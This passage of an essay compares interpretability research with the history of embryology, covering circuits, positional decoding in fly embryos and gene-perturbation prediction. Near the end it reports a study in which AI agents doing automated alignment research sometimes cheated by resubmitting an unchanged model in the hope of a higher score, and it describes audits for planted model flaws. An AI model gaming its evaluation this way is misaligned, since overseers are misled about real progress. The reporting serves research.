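This is encouraging for predicting a large model's behaviour from another training run. But models can make the same predictions with different mechanisms, as the ten runs of Pythia-160m did using between one and five heads. Fehlauer and colleagues also tested no model with more than 410 million weights, so their results do not show that today's largest models agree even more.

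### Finding a description that carries over

The most reliable findings seem to be about how parts work together, not which parts or how many. For example, the two-step mechanism of induction recurs even though the heads differ from run to run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result within individual models. Circuits found using tokens of different frequencies were not identical, but they largely shared a core copying mechanism, in which heads that attend to the previous token were especially common.

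Circuits for some other tasks are only partly alike across models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. The circuits' structures were 52% to 82% similar, and the paper warns against calling them universal on this evidence.

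A description can also be too general to predict anything. "Delta signals help to divide up this region" is true of both the sea star and the sea urchin, but it does not predict what happens when someone blocks Delta. The best description for interpretability is therefore the most general one that still predicts the results of experiments. For induction, this could be the two-step mechanism without the head numbers. Researchers would still have to find the relevant heads in each new model before removing them.

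### Small models as the field's fruit fly

Small open models share many of the fruit fly's advantages. They are cheap to train and easy to experiment on, and different laboratories can study the same one. Pythia-160m comes with checkpoints from throughout ten training runs. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) notes that researchers first described induction heads in models with 1 to 10 million weights, and others have since found them in models more than a hundred times larger. But it also cites work suggesting that small models are qualitatively different from large ones.

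*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared models of different sizes in two families, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Venkatesh removed the most important attention heads one at a time until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. For induction, this took 22 heads in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 28 in one with 6.9 billion, but only 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Disabling a larger model therefore does not always require removing more heads.

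Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share some of their weights. Qwen2.5 uses it and Pythia does not. The two model families were also trained on different data, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the data.

Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the location of the important head in the smallest model did not carry over to the larger ones. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, removing a single head was enough in all three models. That head was in the last layer of the smallest model but in the first layer of the other two.

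The heads in the first layer may not belong to a circuit for this task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama models and two Qwen models have a few heads, typically in the first or second layer, that matter for many tasks. Removing them often made a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Someone could test whether Venkatesh's heads are of this kind by removing them and running the models on unrelated text.

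Small models are even less useful for studying abilities they don't have. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave models stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes while a second character is away, and had them predict where the second character would look for it. Pythia models of every size they tested performed no better than chance. In the OLMo 2 family, which was trained on roughly ten times as much text or more, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved late in training, but the smallest did not.

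Even the two larger models seemed to rely partly on wording. Before further training as chatbots, they did better than chance on false-belief stories only if the final sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is. If it said where the character "looks for" the object, they usually chose the wrong place.

Biologists cannot learn how a placenta forms by studying flies, so they use mice despite the cost. Interpretability researchers could similarly use the larger OLMo 2 models to study what doesn't occur in smaller models, since the developers have published checkpoints from throughout training.

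## How much of development is understood, and how long it took

Biologists can predict some outcomes of development in detail and others hardly at all, so judging how much they understand requires a yardstick. Biderman and colleagues propose one for neural networks. It consists of three abilities, and they expect each to be harder than the one before:

- Predicting training means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
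- Intervening means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it while it is still under way.
- Designing means choosing the properties first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

Developers can already predict a model's final loss fairly well from its size and the available computing power, using formulas called scaling laws. They are much further from being able to design a model to have the properties they want. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics is not enough.

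Biderman and colleagues warn that these abilities are signs of understanding, not understanding itself. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a working recipe by trying enough of them, without knowing why the method works. They contrast this with Charles Darwin's 1862 prediction about an orchid from Madagascar. Its nectar lay at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, so Darwin reasoned that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than forty years later.

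The yardstick also works for embryos, with development in the place of training.

### Whether the egg is computable

In 1994 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether anyone could predict how an embryo will develop, given the complete DNA sequence of the fertilised egg and the location of all its proteins and RNA (quoted in Rosenberg 1997, *Reductionism Redux*). He wrote that after twenty years of dramatic progress, biologists could be excused for thinking that they knew the basic principles and would spend the next twenty years filling in details, but that this was "possibly an illusion". Computing the embryo might mean computing the behaviour of every cell, but he thought it could be feasible if biologists found a simpler description of cells that still accounted for development.

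Rosenberg, a philosopher, takes this as a tentative yes and asks what it would mean. In one sense the answer is trivially yes, because an egg is a physical system that turns molecules into an animal, so some mathematical function describes what it does. Even a believer in vital forces could agree and include those forces in the function. Rosenberg therefore reads the claim in a stricter, reductionist way. Each step must break down into interactions among molecules, cells must be explained as intermediate results, and a fairly small number of genes and rules must account for the great variety of animals. Walter Gehring estimated that a fly needs about 2,500 genes to make an eye. If those genes combined according to 2²⁵⁰⁰ different rules, a number with 753 digits, the function would be useless for prediction or explanation.

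Rosenberg's main evidence that the function is simpler than this is the gene *eyeless*. He argues that if switching on one gene can produce an eye on a fly's leg, the eye must be computable, at least in principle. But the experimenters only supplied a trigger, and the cells of the leg did the rest. Nobody had to know what the other genes do, so the experiment is much better evidence that eye development can be controlled than that it can be computed.

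Wolpert did not think genes and molecules were the most useful level of explanation for everything. He argued about this with the geneticist Antonio García-Bellido in a 1997 conversation, published as *Debatable issues* (Wolpert, Ghysen and García-Bellido, 1998). García-Bellido called gastrulation chemical. Wolpert replied that it was entirely mechanical, because cells cannot change shape without forces, whichever genes are ultimately responsible. A later example supports him. A biologist was studying how a group of cells empty their contents into a neighbour that will become an egg, and a mathematician noticed that the cells behaved like connected balloons. According to the Simons Foundation's *Computing the Egg*, a model based on surface tension then predicted what the biologist saw in her data.

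Wolpert's answer to his own question soon became less hopeful. In *Development* (Wolpert, 2010), the online edition of a chapter from 1995, he suggests that the egg is not computable but biologists will be able to simulate some aspects of its development. *The "computable egg"* (Biasuz, Leggio and colleagues, 2018) describes models that combine several scales, from genes to whole tissues, and draw on better imaging, gene expression in single cells and measurements of physical forces. Biasuz, Leggio and colleagues think these models are starting to explain how the genome controls what each cell does. Stanislav Shvartsman, who leads a research group on the problem, told the Simons Foundation that he hopes to compute the first emergence of complexity, though perhaps not the position of every hair follicle.

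Nobody has yet computed an animal from its egg. The equivalent is easy for neural networks, because anyone with the code, the data and the seed can rerun the training and get essentially the same model, but they won't understand the model any better for having done so. So even if the answer to Wolpert's question is a full yes, biologists will still have something to explain unless they can also say why the computation came out as it did.

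### Reading a cell's position from four proteins

One of the best predictions in embryology is about where stripes of gene expression will form in mutant flies, a much narrower question. It comes from *Optimal decoding of information from a genetic network* (Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of a paper published in *Cell* in 2019.

The researchers measured the four gap proteins in 38 normal embryos of almost the same age. For each position along the body they calculated the average level of each protein and how the levels varied from embryo to embryo. They then turned the table around, using Bayes' rule, to ask where a nucleus with given levels probably is:

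P(position | levels) = P(levels | position) × P(position) ÷ P(levels)

Suppose a certain level of Krüppel is equally common at 45% and 60% of the embryo's length, on either side of the band where the gene is active, and rare everywhere else. A nucleus with that level is equally likely to be in either place. If its level of Hunchback is nine times as common at 45% as at 60%, and the two proteins vary independently, the odds become nine to one in favour of 45%. With all four proteins, the uncertainty in its position falls to about 1% of the embryo's length at nearly every position.

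This information could be present without the embryo using it. Petkova and colleagues tested that with six kinds of mutant that lacked one or two of the three maternal signals that control the gap genes. They measured the gap protein levels and looked them up in the table from normal embryos. If mutant embryos use the proteins in the same way as normal ones, an *eve* stripe should form wherever the levels match those at a normal stripe.

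In embryos without Bicoid, for example, nuclei at 55% of the length have levels that normally occur at 67%, where there is usually a stripe, and the mutants have a stripe at 55%. Nuclei at 23%, near the head, have levels that normally occur at 75%, and the mutants also have a stripe at 23%, apparently a second copy of the seventh. Without adjusting anything to fit the mutants, the researchers correctly predicted 57 sharp stripes across three pair-rule genes, nearly all of them to within the usual variation between embryos. They failed to predict three stripes that appeared, and predicted two that did not.

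This is an excellent prediction about embryos that nobody had used to build the table. But it starts from gap proteins measured in the mutants, so it does not predict how losing Bicoid changes those proteins, and it leaves out how the control DNA of *eve* responds to them. Petkova and colleagues calculated what a perfect reader would conclude from these proteins and found that the embryo does about as well. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) likewise notes that the figure of 1% holds only if cells use the information optimally.

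*Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle* (2023) offers a possible reason why there are four gap genes, a number that other models take from observation. It searched by computer for networks that convey as much information about position as possible. The best networks with three gap genes still left position imprecise in some stretches of the body, and precision was much more even with four.

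Even 1% may not be precise enough. Erez, Friedman and Nitzan (2026), in *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification*, put the number of nuclei along the body at about 90, so each takes up about 1.1% of the length. A typical error of 1% could easily put two neighbours in the wrong order. Identifying one nucleus among 90 takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, but the gap proteins in a single nucleus provide only about 4.4. Adding the levels in neighbouring nuclei raises this to about 7 bits and reduces the error to about 0.2%. Including the neighbours also makes the calculation's predictions of pair-rule patterns more accurate. The neighbouring nuclei therefore contain the missing information, but no experiment has yet shown that a nucleus obtains it from them.

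### Control before explanation

Embryologists often learned to control development before they could explain it. Mangold produced a second body axis about seventy years before anyone could name a protein responsible. Researchers could return a specialised frog nucleus to its embryonic state by putting it in an egg long before they knew what in the egg did this. Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, expect prediction to come first, then intervention, then design.

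The most famous example dates from 2006, when Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned connective-tissue cells from mice into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which can give rise to every tissue in the body. They first added 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells, all at once, and then left genes out to see which were unnecessary. Four genes, each encoding a transcription factor, were enough. The following year researchers did the same with adult human cells.

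By that standard, this looks like design, because the researchers chose an outcome and found a procedure that produces it. But it was largely a search, and only a very small share of the treated cells changed. Biderman and colleagues say that a recipe found by trial can succeed without understanding. Still, biologists already knew enough to make the search manageable, although they did not know why the recipe would work. There are more than six million billion ways to choose four genes out of 20,000, but only about 10,600 ways to choose four out of 24.

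Stem cells can also organise themselves into structures that resemble embryos. In *Inter-cellular Interactions and Patterns*, Siggia (2018) writes that genetics has given biologists a parts list for development, but that they still have to find the principles by which the parts assemble. Siggia recommends studying colonies of human embryonic stem cells, which lack some of the many layers of control that make a whole embryo hard to disturb. When Siggia and colleagues transplanted a patch of cells grown from human stem cells into a chick embryo, the patch acted as an organiser. In 2022, two groups grew mouse stem cells into structures resembling embryos of about eight and a half days, with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain, though most attempts failed.

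Researchers who make embryo models supply suitable cells and conditions, and the cells form the structures themselves. The models are therefore grown systems too, and need explaining as much as embryos do. They are easier to experiment on, but Siggia cautions that biological parts do many things in a dish that they never do in a body, so researchers still have to check the results against real embryos.

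Control has come before understanding in engineering as well. Biderman and colleagues describe how early aviators adjusted their wings by trial and error. The Wright brothers then measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel, and a full theory of flight came later. People can do a lot with a method they can't explain, but they have difficulty knowing when it will stop working.

### Predicting what happens when any gene changes

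The fly's stripes depend on a small set of genes that biologists have studied for decades. It is much harder to predict how changing the activity of any given gene will affect the rest of the cell. Several groups have trained neural networks to do this, sometimes using gene expression data from millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models. One test used an experiment in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together in a line of human leukaemia cells. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. For comparison, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues simply added up the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

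effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

If activating gene A doubles the expression of a third gene and activating gene B quadruples it, this method predicts that activating both will raise it eightfold. All seven models made larger errors than this method did.

An interaction is an effect of a pair of genes that differs from the sum of their separate effects, so simple addition can never predict one. The researchers found about 5,000 interactions among 124,000 possible, or 4%. A model that had learned how genes work together should predict these well, but none of the seven identified them any better than a method that always predicted no change. For single genes missing from the training data, no model consistently did better than always predicting the average response.

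A simple linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line consistently did better than the other methods. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than starting from random numbers. Embryologists similarly could not use better descriptions of normal embryos to determine which part caused what.

Results from 2026 are less one-sided. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. PerturbNet best identified which genes change after a new perturbation or a new combination, but no method worked consistently on cell types absent from its training data. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, show that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. When they tested nine models on people whose cells were unlike those in the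 training data, the predicted and actual changes correlated above 0.9 for every model. Yet the 50 genes that each model predicted would change most overlapped with the actual 50 by only about 35%. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, concludes that the evidence is still inconclusive. In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another favourable result for a simple method, on four datasets.

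An open contest gives a sense of how much is still not understood. In the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, teams predict how unfamiliar lines of human cells respond when researchers turn down each of 300 genes. A team scores 0 for predicting the average response every time and 1 for matching the real cells as closely as a repeat of the experiment would. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a median score of 0.071 in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*.

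Most of this evidence comes from cells in a dish, many of them cancer cells, rather than embryos. An embryo contains many types of cell that influence one another, so predicting its response to an arbitrary mutation should be harder still. Biologists understand some well-studied processes in detail, such as the patterning of the fly's trunk and the sea urchin's gene network during the first 30 hours of development, but they have no comparably detailed understanding of development in general.

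### Why it took so long

Many of the delays came from missing tools. In the late 1960s Wolpert proposed that cells learn their position from a chemical that spreads out from a source and becomes weaker with distance. At first nobody had independent evidence that such a chemical existed. Rosenberg compares the idea to the joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates what needs explaining. About twenty years later molecular biologists had the tools to test the idea, and they identified such chemicals in the fly, including Bicoid, along with the genes that encode them.

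Decoding the gap proteins took even longer. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard described the first gap genes in 1980, and Wieschaus also worked on the decoding study 36 years later. The delay was partly because researchers needed a way to measure all four proteins precisely in the same embryo. But geneticists had also mostly asked which genes an embryo needs. Asking how much the proteins' exact levels reveal about position required ideas from information theory, which physicists on the team contributed.

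A question can be impossible to state without the right concept. In the 1997 discussion, García-Bellido said that growth and the control of size were quantitative problems and that biologists lacked "the mentality to deal with it". When asked what he would study if he were starting again, Wolpert mentioned what determines the number of filtering units in a kidney, but admitted he did not know how to pose the question.

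Biologists also spent years on the wrong questions. Those looking for the organizer's signal asked what instructs cells to become neural, when in frogs they needed to ask what stops cells from becoming skin. Such mistakes are much easier to recognise afterwards. Alain Ghysen, who moderated the 1997 discussion, asked what controls the intricate shape of each joint in a fly's leg. García-Bellido thought this might be the wrong question. He said that nothing controls the shape in that much detail, because it results from many genes that each do something crude and also work elsewhere in the body. He compared it to asking why it is raining now. Wolpert rejected this comparison and wanted to know which genes put a particular bump on a particular bone. Since two leading biologists could not agree on which questions were worth asking, interpretability researchers should not expect to know in advance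 which of theirs are.

### Which delays neural networks remove

Most of the delays that came from missing tools don't apply to neural networks. Petkova and colleagues used preserved, stained embryos, so each one showed a single moment and they had to arrange the embryos by age. Interpretability researchers can record all the activity in a network at every saved checkpoint. Biologists have only recently been able to switch some signals in a living embryo on and off. The Simons Foundation describes a doctoral student who uses blue light to do this with one signalling molecule in fly embryos during gastrulation. In a network, researchers can switch any component on or off, undo the change exactly, and try again on an identical copy.

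Better access to a system does not supply the concepts needed to understand it. Siggia notes that each of the six or so signalling pathways that pattern the early vertebrate embryo appears in more than 20,000 papers, yet new theoretical ideas about them still usually require new data. Interpretability researchers can collect as much data as they like, but they are still unsure what the parts of a network are. Their problem is more like Wolpert's kidney than the search for Bicoid. Outsiders also rarely get checkpoints from the training runs of the largest models, so they lack some of the tools as well.

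Companies replace their models quickly, which is a difficulty embryologists did not have. A fly today has the same gap genes as a fly in 1980, so biologists could build on each other's findings for decades. Anthropic published its study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By August 2026 its researchers were working with Claude Opus 4.8, and that autumn the team in the Virtual Cell Challenge was using Claude Opus 5. A general mechanism such as induction may well survive these changes, but researchers have to make a new list of features for each model.

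### Forecasts of a shorter route

Amodei expects interpretability to advance much faster than embryology did. In 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on it becoming an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Amodei worried that even this might be too slow, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027.

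His forecast is about diagnosis, which is easier than explanation. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the organ around it developed, and embryologists could recognise many malformations long before they knew the causes. The slow progress in explaining development therefore doesn't refute his forecast.

But it is hard to know whether a method detects most problems when nobody knows how many there are. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Exercises like this can measure how often auditors find planted flaws. But even if auditors found eight out of ten, they might find a much smaller share of the flaws that arise on their own in training, because those may take forms that nobody has thought to plant.

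Amodei also argues from the recent pace of progress. He says researchers could now trace a network's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, which they could not do a year earlier. Wolpert had similar grounds for optimism in 1994, after two decades of rapid discoveries, but in 2018 Siggia still wrote that biologists had the parts and lacked the principles. Needham's guess about the organizer's signal was more accurate, but he had allowed for a long search.

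The 2027 goal now looks too early, given Hubinger's warning that auditing models was becoming very hard. A date between 2030 and 2035 is more plausible, at least for kinds of problem researchers already know how to produce and recognise. The history of embryology gives less reason to expect a full explanation by then, because the delays caused by missing concepts and wrong questions are not much shorter for networks.

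### What AI agents change

Amodei's forecast could still prove too cautious if AI systems do much of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI systems can do one part of that research. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safeguards. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

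For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 40% on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, while one that achieved 80% on the first and 0% on the second would score zero. This made it pointless to do well on one test by neglecting another. The evaluators also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general tasks.

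For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

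Claude Sonnet 5 then tried the same thing on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

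On the yardstick, this is strong evidence of intervention, because the agents quickly and cheaply found training that reduces a known failure. Like Takahashi and Yamanaka's experiment, it was an informed search, and a successful method does not by itself explain why the model behaved badly. Biderman and colleagues worry that automated research will encourage people to confuse optimisation with understanding. The agents also need a test to optimise. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no such test, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment take much longer than 30 minutes.

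The Virtual Cell Challenge shows what people still contributed when good tests were scarce. Agents worked on it for 34 days and ran 4,550 experiments, but they could submit only two entries a day to the official test. They therefore built their own imitation of it and revised the imitation whenever its scores differed from the official ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.24 for the first version and as high as 0.88 for later ones. The official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, which put the entry 123rd out of 1,458.

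The largest single gain came after the human researcher noticed that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero for every entry. That part gave no credit until the error fell below a fixed threshold, so the agents could not tell whether a change had made the error better or worse. Once they began to track the error directly, the score rose from about 0.13 to 0.18. The salamander tissue that misled embryologists in the 1930s had the opposite fault, since it responded to almost anything, but neither test could separate better answers from worse ones. Agents can repeat experiments far faster than Spemann's colleagues could, but a test like that would still waste their time until a person or an agent noticed the flaw.
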